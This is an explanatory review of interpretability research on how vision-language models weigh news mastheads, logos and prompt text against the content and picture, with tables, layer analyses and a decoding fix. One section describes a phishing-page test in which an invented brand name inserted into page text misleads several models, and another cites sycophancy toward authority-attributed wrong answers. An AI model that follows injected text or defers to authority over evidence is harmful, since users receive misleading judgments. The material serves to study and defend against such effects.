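The most detailed attempt to trace a logo's effect through the layers of a language model concerns news pages. It comes from a July 2026 study using CueTrust, a benchmark that measures how far signs of an article's source sway a VLM. The study asked the model whether an article was credible when the masthead (the outlet's name or logo at the top of the page) and the reporting pointed to different answers. The two cues therefore compete to influence a judgment, whereas a logo on an object competes to influence what the model calls the object.

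Most of the measurements come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers and started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a text-only model.

### Eight outlets and six articles

The researchers prepared six neutral articles on subjects such as a reservoir, a telescope and coral, and turned each into a picture of a web page. They tested four masthead conditions: no logo, an invented outlet's masthead, a real outlet's name in plain type, and a real outlet's logo. Of the eight real outlets, four had a high reputation for credibility and four had a low one. Each article's text stayed the same, so any difference between outlets came from the page around it.

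The model had to answer yes or no, and the researchers computed

credibility score = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

The score has the same form as the margin between two names, and it is the logarithm of the odds of "Yes" over "No".

| Outlet | Score with name in plain type | Score with logo |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | +6.32 | +4.76 |
| Reuters | +5.80 | +6.00 |
| The Guardian | +4.42 | +4.63 |
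| BBC | +3.91 | +5.92 |
| Daily Mail | +1.48 | −0.12 |
| Daily Mirror | +1.06 | +0.94 |
| The Sun | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | −1.08 |

The log-odds of a "Yes" vary by 10.91 across the outlets' names and by 7.08 across their logos. Counting only "Yes" and "No" answers, the probability of a "Yes" is 99.8% when the New York Times's name is above the article and 1% when the National Enquirer's is.

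Logos look weaker than names by this measure almost entirely because of the Enquirer. Without it, the range is 6.98 for names and 6.67 for logos. The gap between the two groups' averages is also similar, at 5.79 for names and 5.56 for logos.

The researchers describe the logo as a separate visual channel. Compared with the outlet's plain name, the BBC's logo raised the score by 2.01, but the New York Times logo lowered it by 1.56. Most of these logos are names in distinctive lettering, which the model could have read, so they are a weaker test of purely visual recognition than McDonald's arches without the word.

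Page design was a possible confound, because all four high-reputation outlets had a broadsheet layout and all four low-reputation ones had a tabloid layout. On pages without a logo, the two layouts differed by only about 1 log-odds, too little to explain the results. With screenshots of seven of the outlets' real websites, the range was 9.25 and the outlets fell in nearly the same order.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the wording of the question. The range for names was 10.91 with one wording, but it fell to 4.48 when the question asked whether the article was "reliable" and to 3.30 when it asked about "trust". The outlets' reputations still affected the score under all five wordings the researchers tried.

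### The masthead against the sourcing

To make the logo and the content conflict, the researchers wrote two more versions of each article. The well-sourced version attributed its claims to named people and public records. The red-flag version relied on sensational framing and phrases such as "sources say". Both versions contained the same facts and named source, and their lengths were within 8% of each other.

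| Masthead | Well-sourced article | Red-flag article |
|---|---|---|
| High-reputation outlet | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Low-reputation outlet | −1.00 | −4.21 |

When the outlet's logo and the article's content conflicted, the average credibility rating matched the logo. An article with red flags was still rated credible under a respected outlet's name, and a well-sourced article was rated not credible under a tabloid's. The researchers single out the Enquirer as the exception that stayed negative even with good sourcing, so that outlet may account for much of the −1.00 average.

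They summarized the balance in a Source-Override Index. It comes from a regression that estimates how much each cue contributes to the score:

score = β₀ + β_cue × cue + β_content × content + error

Source-Override Index = |β_cue| / |β_content|

An index above 1 means that changing the source cue moves the score more than changing the content does. The four cells of the table contain equal numbers of pictures, so the index can be calculated from their averages. Changing the masthead moves the score by 5.87 for well-sourced articles and 5.79 for red-flag ones, an average of 5.83. Changing the content moves it by 3.29 under one masthead and 3.21 under the other, an average of 3.25. The index is 5.83 / 3.25 = 1.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.41 to 2.36.

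The index depends on which outlets and articles the researchers contrasted. It would be lower if the two outlets had similar standing, or if the articles contained obvious falsehoods instead of vague attributions. An index of 1.79 therefore doesn't mean that Qwen2.5-VL-7B generally gives a source nearly twice as much weight as the evidence.

The model easily recognized the poor sourcing. When it was asked a second question, about the sourcing alone, its scores barely changed with the masthead. Well-sourced articles averaged +2.17 under high-reputation mastheads and +2.40 under low-reputation ones, while red-flag articles averaged −7.27 and −6.99, respectively.

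### Other cues and other models

CueTrust applies the same index to four other cues, with a generic masthead on every page. The domain test puts nytimes.com or infowars.com in the browser's address bar. The author test compares a byline for the journalist Bob Woodward with "a contributor". In the authority test, the text cites either a named expert or an anonymous "person familiar with the matter". The format test compares a broadsheet page with a social media post.

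| Model | Outlet | Domain | Authority | Author | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.44 | 1.93 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.79 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| InternVL3-2B | 1.27 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 1.12 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.64 | 1.33 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| InternVL3-14B | 1.34 | 3.13 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
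| SmolVLM-2B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only the outlet and its domain outweighed the content. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on who published the article rather than on signs of authority in general. The author test doesn't settle this, because the byline contrast was much milder than the domain contrast. InfoWars has a reputation for unreliability, which an unnamed contributor lacks. A byline naming a journalist known for fabricating stories would be a fairer comparison.

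The pattern also doesn't hold in every model. In SmolVLM-2B, no cue outweighed the content. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, format had almost the same index as the outlet, and its effect was statistically significant. The value of 1.12 for format in InternVL3-2B was not statistically significant.

A high index can also reflect a weak response to the content. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has nearly twice the index of the 7B version, but its scores for the eight outlets span only 3.87 log-odds, compared with 10.90 for the 7B. Logit scales differ between models, so these ranges are not strictly comparable either. Within the InternVL3 family, reliance on the domain grew with model size, but the index for the outlet did not rise steadily.

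### The layers at which the outlet takes effect

A linear probe separated the high-reputation outlets from the others with 100% accuracy at every layer from layer 1 onward. The researchers rejected this result as evidence about where the model judges credibility, because each outlet has its own name and a probe can learn which names belong to which group even if the layer contains no assessment of the outlets' credibility.

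*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes a check for this problem. A control task has arbitrary labels, so a probe's success on it comes from the probe's own capacity to learn. When the CueTrust researchers gave the outlets random labels, their probes still averaged 64% accuracy.

The simple probe may have used shortcuts besides names, since it also succeeded on outlets absent from its training set. Layout could explain this, because all the high-reputation outlets shared one page design and all the low-reputation outlets shared another.

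The researchers then trained a regression probe to predict the credibility score itself, again testing it on outlets left out of its training data. Its R², the share of the variation in scores it explained, peaked at 0.79 at layer 19. Predicting a score is harder than sorting outlets into two groups, but the layout may have helped the probe here too.

For causal evidence, the researchers used activation patching. They took pages with the same layout from the Daily Mail and the National Enquirer and copied the residual stream at the last token from the Mail run into the Enquirer run, one layer at a time. The patching score shows how far the verdict moved toward that of the Daily Mail:

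| Layer patched | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Before layer 19, the last token held almost none of the information about the outlet that affected the answer, but by layer 21 it held most of it. These layers are late in the language model, 68% to 75% of the way through.

By layer 21, the patch also turned the verdict from "No" to "Yes". A simpler explanation than the model changing its answer partway through is that the patch gradually moved the score from one page's value toward the other's, crossing zero along the way. Suppose the two pages have the scores from the plain-name condition, −4.59 for the Enquirer and +1.48 for the Mail, 6.07 apart. Covering 54% of that distance brings the score to −1.3, and covering 85% brings it to +0.6. The sign changes once the patching score passes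 4.59 / 6.07, or 0.76. With the New York Times as the donor, the same patching scores would have flipped the verdict at an earlier layer.

The flip therefore shows that the patch carries enough information to reverse the verdict, but not that the verdict reverses during an ordinary run. To test that, a researcher would need to measure the credibility score at successive layers while the model processes a single page.

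Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an activation copied from a late layer already reflects all the earlier processing that fed into it. The model may have computed the outlet's reputation at the image tokens or the words of the question, and layers 19 to 21 may only move the result to the last token. Patching a single position cannot distinguish this from a judgment that forms in those layers.

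The starting layer also depends on the pages. In a later experiment with different page pairs, the patching score was already 0.46 at layer 18, compared with 0.05 for the Mail and the Enquirer. The score therefore seems to rise around layers 18 to 21 rather than jump sharply at layer 19.

### A second model, and a text-only relative

The researchers repeated the patching in InternVL3-8B, and the patching score rose at a similar relative depth, from 0.00 at 57% of the model's depth to 0.48 at 64% and 0.53 at 68%. They present this as a replication in a second model family.

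The two models are closely related. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *InternVL3* that the language model in InternVL3-8B started from Qwen2.5-7B, and the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B also comes from the Qwen2.5 series. The vision encoders and later training differ, so the result shows that the effect persists across those differences, but it is limited evidence about VLMs built on another language model.

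Evidence from text points to the same layers. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct false statements with different degrees of authority, such as an assertion that grass is definitely purple or an unverified rumor that it is. They found a direction in the activations that separated high from low authority, then swapped the values along it between matching prompts. This closed 68% of the difference in how often the model followed the false statement. The effects rose after layer 16 and peaked around layers 18 to 20.

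This match suggests that the VLM inherited some of its processing of source authority from the text model. If so, the late effect of a masthead may have little to do with vision. The comparison is limited because Shih and colleagues studied whether a model accepts a claim that contradicts its stored knowledge. Their authority cues also had strong effects in text, whereas the authority cue in CueTrust had almost none.

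### Credibility features and steering

The CueTrust researchers next looked for individual features that represent the outlet's reputation. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last token's state at layer 20. This network rewrites an activation as a combination of at most 32 features from a set of 28,672. One feature was active for the New York Times, Reuters and the BBC, and another for the Enquirer, the Sun and the Mirror. Similar features appeared in all five autoencoders that the researchers trained from different random starting points.

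Adding the low-credibility feature to New York Times pages lowered their score by 3.63, from +6.25 to +2.62. Adding the high-credibility feature to Enquirer pages raised theirs by 1.62, to −3.19. Both scores moved in the expected direction, but not far enough to reverse the verdict.

The researchers then used the low-credibility direction to weaken the masthead's influence. They added it only to pages from high-reputation outlets, which lowered the score of the red-flag articles on those pages from +1.58 to −0.76. The gap between these articles and red-flag articles from low-reputation outlets shrank by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44, while the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to the content. Stronger steering reduced the gap to 0.23.

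They call the intervention selective partly because the score for low-reputation pages stayed at −4.21, but it could not have changed because they did not steer those pages. A stronger result is that steering along the same direction lowered the scores of respected outlets outside the original eight, such as NPR and Al Jazeera, at 61% of the original rate. This suggests that the direction represents credibility in general, though a direction that simply made "No" more likely could have a similar effect. Applying it to unrelated yes-or-no questions would distinguish the two.

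Instructing the model to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore the outlet worked better than steering. It reduced the gap by 89% and lowered the index from 1.79 to 0.05. The model's sensitivity to the content of high-reputation pages rose from 3.29 to 8.02, which shows that it could use the content even with the masthead present.

Instructions don't always have this effect. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked language models to choose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event, all presented as text. Telling the models not to favor any source did little, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. That instruction told the models what to avoid but not what to base their choice on. The CueTrust prompt did tell the model what to use instead, and the CueTrust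 articles contained planted differences in quality.

### Signal size or a privileged route

A masthead could outweigh an article's sourcing in two ways. A separate mechanism might carry the outlet's identity to the answer and shut out the content. Or the same mechanism might process both, with the masthead producing the larger signal. The CueTrust researchers favor the second explanation.

Without patching, pages that differed only in the outlet were 10.4 log-odds apart, and pages that differed only in the sourcing were 3.6 apart. Patching between the pages in each pair gave similar average scores over layers 19 to 21, at 0.76 for the outlet and 0.75 for the sourcing. At layer 21, both kinds of patch scored 0.86, which amounts to a shift of about 8.9 log-odds for the outlet and 3.1 for the sourcing.

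Equal patching scores show that information about the outlet and the content reaches the last token at about the same depth, but they are weak evidence for a shared pathway. The curves would be the same if two separate groups of attention heads delivered the outlet and the content in the same layers. For such questions, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, which affects only one chosen connection between components.

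The scores in the conflict table support the signal-size explanation more directly. Good sourcing raised the score by 3.29 under high-reputation mastheads and by 3.21 under low-reputation ones. If a strong masthead shut out the content, sourcing should have mattered less under the high-reputation mastheads. The masthead's effect was also nearly the same for both kinds of article. Replacing a low-reputation masthead with a high-reputation one raised the score by 5.87 for well-sourced articles and by 5.79 for red-flag articles, from −4.21 to +1.58.

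On this account, the components that make the model follow the masthead when it conflicts with the content would be the same ones that produce a verdict when the two agree, so there may be no separate override mechanism. Removing these components could make the model worse at judging credibility in general, including from the content. It would be better to change how much weight the model gives each signal, as the instruction to use the evidence apparently did.

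Other research suggests that a source can affect a model differently in other tasks. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three text-only models medical questions with hints that attributed a wrong answer to people of varying expertise. They report that a critical late layer erased the representation of the correct answer, more strongly for higher authorities. Erasure would be closer to a true override than adding two signals together. However, their evidence comes from the logit lens and probes, so the correct answer may have survived in a form these methods could not detect.

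Some source signals also appear separable from other social cues. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) removed a direction associated with sources from three families of open-weight models. The models then followed wrong answers endorsed by a source 65 to 80 percentage points less often, while removing a direction for the user's opinion had much less effect. An equivalent test for news pages would remove an outlet direction and check whether the model still responds to content as before. The steering experiment came close to this test, but it reduced the response to content by a quarter, which suggests that outlet and content are not fully separate in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

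### How far the case meets the test

In the test for a late override, the article's sourcing replaces the identity signal, and the masthead is the competing cue. The first condition is only partly met. The model can assess the sourcing when asked, so the image tokens must contain that information, at least if the picture comes before the question. But no measurement shows a middle layer favoring the verdict that the content supports. The patching results suggest that information about the content and the outlet reached the last token together, so there is no obvious stage at which the model favored the content over the outlet.

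The results meet the second condition on average, because the verdict followed the masthead in both kinds of conflict. They also meet most of the third, because changing only the masthead changed the answer, and the masthead's effect on the last token appeared in the second half of the language model. The effect may have begun earlier at other positions.

The masthead and the article occupy mostly different image tokens, so a researcher could patch them separately, as in the proposed test with the clock and its note. Reading the credibility score at every layer would show whether it ever changes sign on a page that has the BBC's masthead but an article with red flags.

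Even a positive result would show only that the masthead affected the model's judgment of credibility. The model answered only "Yes" or "No", so the experiment did not test whether the masthead could make it misidentify something in the picture. A judgment of credibility can take both the outlet and the article's content into account, whereas putting a rival's badge on a car does not change who designed it.

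### When trusting the masthead is reasonable

Relying on a source's reputation can be reasonable when a reader knows nothing else about an article. The model's scores for the eight outlets had a rank correlation of 0.88 with ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. With so few outlets, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.26 to 1.00. The model also gave the Daily Mail a mildly positive score despite the website's low rating.

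Bayes' rule even prescribes adding the two signals, if they are independent given the article's true credibility:

final log-odds = log-odds from the source + log-likelihood ratio of the content

Good sourcing multiplied the odds of a "Yes" by about 26, and a respected masthead by about 340. Combining the two effects this way is sound, so whether the model trusts mastheads too much depends on whether those weights match the real reliability of outlets and articles, which we can't determine from this experiment. The scores also changed a lot with the wording of the question, which is a reason not to read them as calibrated probabilities.

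Relying on a source is harder to defend when the content clearly favors another option. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models as agents that searched the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They compared pairs of results in which one met exactly one more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted only the cases where the agent selected one of the two. The agents chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a website the model preferred and the better one came from a website the model tended to avoid. They chose it 2% of the time when the websites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both websites were neutral.

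This preference may partly make up for information the agent lacks, since a familiar hotel site could have advantages that don't appear in a search result. Song and colleagues found that supplying missing information reduced the preference.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting statements about fictional people, places and products. The models generally preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users, but repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse this preference, even though repetition adds no new evidence.

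## A sentence in the prompt that contradicts the picture

The most explicit published claim of a late override comes from research on conflicts between a picture and a sentence in the prompt. In 2026, researchers reported that VLMs often favor the picture's answer in their middle layers and then switch to the text's answer near the output. Other experiments show that whether the text overrides the picture depends on the model, the clarity of the picture and the order of the inputs.

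### How often false text wins

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten VLMs on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematics and web pages. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote two similar short texts, one supporting the right answer and the other supporting a wrong answer. A picture of a pizza with green pepper, for example, came with a sentence describing green broccoli florets. A third version used an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The prompts warned the models that the text might contain errors.

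The researchers measured

text preference ratio = answers matching the text / (answers matching the text + answers matching the picture)

They counted only questions for which the model gave one answer from the text alone and a different one from the picture alone.

On photographs, false text cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 79.5% to 28.7%, and the model's text preference ratio was 85.5%. The 34B version's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 42.9%, with a ratio of 67.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 70.8%, and Claude Sonnet's did not fall. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so it can understate the damage. Qwen2-VL-7B lost 35 points of accuracy, although its ratio was only 29%.

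Instructions had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's average ratio was 16.8% when the prompt told it to focus on the text and 14.2% when the prompt told it to focus on the image. Fine-tuning worked better. After training on 1,000 examples, LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 71.3% of the photograph questions correctly when the prompt contained false text. Its accuracy with true text fell from 92.3% to 87.6%, which matters because the text in a prompt is often right.

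Deng and colleagues attribute the bias to training data. If a model learns from N text-only examples and M examples that include pictures, their upper bound on its error with pictures contains the term

N / (N + M) × cross-modal error

The corresponding term for text-only inputs has M instead of N in the numerator. With 99 text-only examples for every one with a picture, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01. But an upper bound only limits the error, and does not show that the error is that large or that the model's mistakes favor the text.

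A false claim can also be part of the question. In *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built 20,000 questions that assume something the picture contradicts, such as "What color is the ball?" when the picture has no ball. Most of the models they tested tended to accept the assumption. These questions test whether a model rejects a false premise, but they are less useful for studying a late override, because a missing ball has no true color for the text to replace.

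### An invented brand in a web page's text

The brand-recognition task in *Words or Vision* is closer to the conflicts between logos and products. It uses 2,500 samples from research on phishing, in which a fraudulent page imitates a well-known company's site. The model receives a screenshot of the page and text extracted from its HTML, and has to name the brand. Here the visual design supports the right answer and the text competes with it.

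The researchers created the conflict by inserting an invented brand into the text. In their example, the screenshot shows an Adobe login page, and the added sentence is "The official webpage of MobrisPremier". The rest of the text still mentions Adobe. The researchers' prompt described the screenshot as the primary source and warned that the text might contain noise or attacks, so a reasonable reading of the question would not explain the answer "MobrisPremier".

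| Model | Screenshot only | With original text | With invented brand added | With unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 90.2% | 90.6% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 89.5% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 89.7% | 88.9% | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 66.3% | 68.3% | 53.5% | 52.8% |
| Phi-3.5 | 84.4% | 83.8% | 60.7% | 16.4% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 87.4% | 87.3% | 41.4% | 60.9% |

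The fairest comparison is between the original text and the same text with the invented brand. In that comparison, Molmo lost 46 points, Phi-3.5 lost 23, and Qwen2-VL-7B lost 2.

The unrelated passages in the last column named no rival brand, yet they hurt Phi-3.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B much more than the invented name did. Most of the difficulty for those two models may therefore come from having a long irrelevant text in the prompt, rather than from trusting what the text claims. Molmo shows the clearest effect of the false name itself.

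The invented brand also appeared alongside correct text from the page. A model that answered "Adobe" could have taken the name from that text instead of the screenshot, so the task may underestimate how often false text would override visual evidence alone. Deng and colleagues recorded answers for this task but took no readings at individual layers.

### Models that favor the picture

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) found that some models have the opposite bias, toward the picture. They paired pictures with false captions, such as a photograph of a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked either what the picture showed or what the caption said. Each question listed five possible answers, including the picture's and the caption's. Asking both kinds of question can reveal a bias in either direction, whereas asking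 only about the picture can reveal only a bias toward text.

InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost much more accuracy when the question was about the caption, so the picture interfered with their reading of plain text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the pictured object correctly 91.7% of the time on Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, but only 34.5% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and their weaker visual evidence may have made the caption more influential.

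To test whether the models had lost one of the two answers, Hua and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the picture's label and the caption's label. After the early layers, both probes were very accurate, whichever source the question asked about, so the models encoded both answers. Another probe predicted whether the picture and caption agreed. Its accuracy peaked later, approaching 100% in the final layers, so the models also encoded information about the conflict.

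The researchers next measured whether the picture or the caption had more influence on the overall arrangement of the activations. They used k-means to group the activations by similarity, without giving it any labels, and scored how well the groups matched the picture labels and the caption labels. They then subtracted the caption score from the picture score, so a positive difference means the picture dominates. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the picture, the difference was +0.57 on Pascal VOC but −0.28 on CIFAR-100, where the groups matched the caption labels better.

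Across all models, datasets and question types, this difference correlated with accuracy at 0.94. The correlation is weak evidence of where in the network the model chose between the sources, because the researchers computed it from the last layer. Activations in that layer already largely determine the answer, so a state that leads to "cat" should resemble other states that lead to "cat".

The team also looked for attention heads that influence the choice between caption and picture. They multiplied each head's output at the last token by values from −10 to 10 and watched how Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers changed. Three heads stood out in its 28-layer language model. A "router" head in layer 11 helped the model report whichever source the question asked about. A head in layer 13 pushed answers toward the caption regardless of the question, and one in layer 19 pushed them toward the picture.

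Multiplying the router head's output by 10 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures from 34.5% to 44.5%. The same change to the picture head raised it to 47.5%, but on Pascal VOC it lowered accuracy on captions from 86.0% to 55.0%. These heads can affect the outcome, though a tenfold increase may produce effects they don't have in a normal run. Two of the three heads are in the first half of the language model, which suggests that at least part of the selection happens before the late layers.

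### What tips the balance

A fixed preference for text or pictures cannot explain why one model behaves so differently on two datasets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, propose that a model's choice depends on how certain it would be from each source alone, together with a stable preference of its own. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when one answer has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread out, and computed

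relative uncertainty = 2 × (H_text − H_picture) / (H_text + H_picture)

If the entropy is 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the picture, the result is −1.0, so the model is more certain of its answer from the text than from the picture. The researchers used an artificial dataset to vary how hard the picture and the text were to interpret. For example, they could make a red square smaller or partly hide it, and replace a plain false statement about its color with a clue, such as that the square has the color of a morpho butterfly's wings. All six models became steadily less likely to follow the text as their uncertainty about it rose relative to their uncertainty about the picture.

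The point at which a model follows the text and the picture equally often indicates its own preference. Qwen-VL models reached that point only when the text was easier than the picture, so they leaned toward pictures. LLaVA models were neutral or leaned toward text.

Blurring a picture has the effect this account predicts. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B increasingly blurred pictures, both alone and with text that contradicted them.

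| Picture | Accuracy from picture alone | Picture's answer in a conflict | Text's answer in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| Slight blur | 84.1% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| Medium blur | 77.4% | 14.1% | 74.0% |
| Strong blur | 65.1% | 3.2% | 84.7% |

With the strongest blur, the model could still answer about two thirds of the questions from the picture alone, but it almost never gave the picture's answer when the text disagreed. A correct answer from the picture alone therefore does not show that the visual evidence is strong enough to outweigh contradictory text.

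The order of the inputs can also affect which one a model follows. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models two passages that supported different wrong answers, one as ordinary text and the other as a picture of text. They scored each model from −100, for always following the text, to +100, for always following the picture. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored −69 when the picture came first and +74 when the text came first. Eight of the 13 models changed their preference with the order, and seven of those eight preferred whichever source came last.

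On the same dataset, newer commercial models did not show a general bias toward text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored +79 and +85 in the two orders, and GPT-5.4 scored +2 and +63. Pictures of passages require reading instead of object recognition, so these scores may not apply to a photograph of a teapot. In *Words or Vision*, Phi-3.5 followed the text more when the text came before the picture, the reverse of the usual pattern here. In that order, the image tokens can also attend to the false text, which gives the text another way to influence the answer.

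### The claim of a late-layer textual override

In *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) investigated whether VLMs fail to encode the answer shown in a picture, or encode it but then give a different one. They built Conflict-VQA, which has 5,969 questions about the presence, color, attributes, number, position or activity of things in photographs. For each photograph, GPT-4o wrote two short descriptions that were identical except for one statement. In one example, the factual description of a gray-haired man describes his hair as gray, and the false one describes it as blond.

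After two researchers checked every item, the team discarded about 8% of the candidates. For the layer analysis, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all five trials with the factual description. This left 1,212 questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 2,506 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 5,252 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

This filter was meant to exclude failures of perception, but it does not fully do so because the factual description states the right answer. A model that ignored the picture and copied "gray" from the text would pass all five trials, then answer "blond" when the description changed. Li and colleagues would count that as a failure to resolve a conflict, even if the model had never recognized the man's hair color. A stricter filter would give the model the picture and the question without the description.

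The researchers followed the two answers through the layers with the logit lens and computed the Modal Dominance Ratio at each one:

MDR = log(probability of the picture's answer / probability of the text's answer)

This equals the margin at that layer. An MDR of +2 means that the layer favors "gray" over "blond" by about 7 to 1.

When LLaVA-1.6-7B answered correctly, its average MDR stayed positive at every layer, whichever description it was given. When the false description misled the model, the average was positive in the early and middle layers but negative in the late ones. Li and colleagues call this pattern late-layer textual override.

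In the main example, a photograph shows a yellow banana beside brown donuts, and the description says the banana is brown. The MDR peaked around layer 15. At layers 19 to 21, "yellow" was the top-ranked word in the whole vocabulary. After layer 21, "brown" replaced it at the top and "yellow" fell to about tenth.

### Locating the transition

The researchers needed a way to find the switch without knowing the right answer. They first looked for the layer at which the entropy of the predictions drops most. In their models, this happened 25% to 40% of the way through the network. From that layer onward, they compared the predictions of neighboring layers using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ:

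JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

Here P and Q are the predictions of two neighboring layers over the whole vocabulary, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. The transition layer is the one after which the JSD is largest. Its median position was 75% of the way through the network.

Correct and incorrect answers had large transitions at similar depths, so a transition alone does not indicate an error. The researchers therefore subtracted the average MDR before the transition from the average after it. A negative result means a shift toward the text. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the result was negative in 85% of failures, but positive in 89% of the conflicts the model resolved correctly and in 91% of cases without a conflict.

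These percentages are less informative than they seem, because the average after the transition includes the layers closest to the output. The researchers had already sorted the cases by the final answer, so the MDR in those layers should usually be negative for failures and positive for successes. The direction of the shift would therefore be linked to the outcome even if the transition had no special role. Predicting the outcome using only layers well before the output would be more informative.

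A model can shift toward the text even if it already favored the text, as when its MDR falls from −0.5 to −3.0. The 85% figure is therefore not the share of failures in which the model initially favored the picture's answer.

### Restoring the earlier answer

Li and colleagues turned their analysis into a repair called CALRD, short for Conflict-Aware Layer Reference Decoding. It takes the top-ranked word at the transition layer and checks whether its probability survives to the output:

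anchor confidence = probability of that word at the transition layer

retention = the smaller of 1 and (final probability / anchor confidence)

λ = anchor confidence × (1 − retention)

new logits = (1 − λ) × final logits + λ × transition-layer logits

When the word loses probability, λ simplifies to the word's probability at the transition layer minus its final probability. The repair is therefore strongest when the word's probability is high at the transition layer and ends near zero.

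Suppose a picture shows a teapot and the prompt says it is a lamp. At the transition layer, "teapot" has a probability of 0.70 and a margin over "lamp" of +2.0. At the output, its probability is 0.10 and its margin is −2.0. The calculation is

retention = 0.10 / 0.70 = 0.14

λ = 0.70 × (1 − 0.14) = 0.60

new margin = 0.40 × (−2.0) + 0.60 × 2.0 = +0.4

The answer changes back to "teapot". If λ had been 0.40, the new margin would have been −0.4 and the model would still have answered "lamp".

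The formulas don't distinguish an answer based on the picture from one based on the text. If "lamp" has a probability of 0.70 at the transition layer and the late layers correctly reduce it to 0.10, λ is again 0.60, and the repair pushes the model back toward the mistake. CALRD works only to the extent that confident predictions at the transition layer are right more often than the final answers that replace them.

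The researchers tested CALRD on all of Conflict-VQA and on PhD-icc, a set of 16,844 pairs of yes-or-no questions with misleading text. The table gives accuracy when the model always picks the most likely next token.

| Model | Conflict-VQA, factual text | Conflict-VQA, false text | False text with CALRD | PhD-icc | PhD-icc with CALRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 50.7% | 39.6% | 44.1% | 41.1% | 49.6% |
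| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38.7% | 36.2% | 41.9% | 27.7% | 36.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.9% | 42.4% | 49.5% | 28.2% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.2% | 65.6% | 70.2% | 51.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 75.6% | 77.4% | 60.3% | 63.7% |

The largest gain was 9.4 points, for InstructBLIP on PhD-icc when it sampled randomly from the most likely tokens. On Conflict-VQA, Qwen3-VL-8B's gain equaled only about 12% of the accuracy it lost to the false text, compared with 57% for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

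The drawbacks were small in most of the tests. CALRD increased the time per token in LLaVA-1.5 from 18.3 to 19.8 milliseconds and used about 80 MB more memory. It improved scores on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are absent from a picture. In image descriptions it usually reduced invented objects, though in LLaVA-1.6 with random sampling their share of all mentioned objects rose from 10.5% to 11.5%.

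The more important risk is that CALRD could undo the effect of useful text, such as a sentence in the prompt that corrects the model's mistaken first reading of a blurry picture. The POPE and description tests include no such sentence. Running CALRD on Conflict-VQA with the factual descriptions would be a simple first check, although the clear pictures would make it easy to pass.

### What the gains and layer readings support

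Better accuracy is only indirect evidence that CALRD restores an answer that the false text had displaced. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, switching from factual to false text lowered accuracy on Conflict-VQA by 2.5 points. CALRD then raised it by 5.7 points, above the model's accuracy with factual text and no CALRD. At least some of the gain therefore probably came from correcting other kinds of errors. CALRD's improvement on POPE, which has no misleading text, also suggests this.

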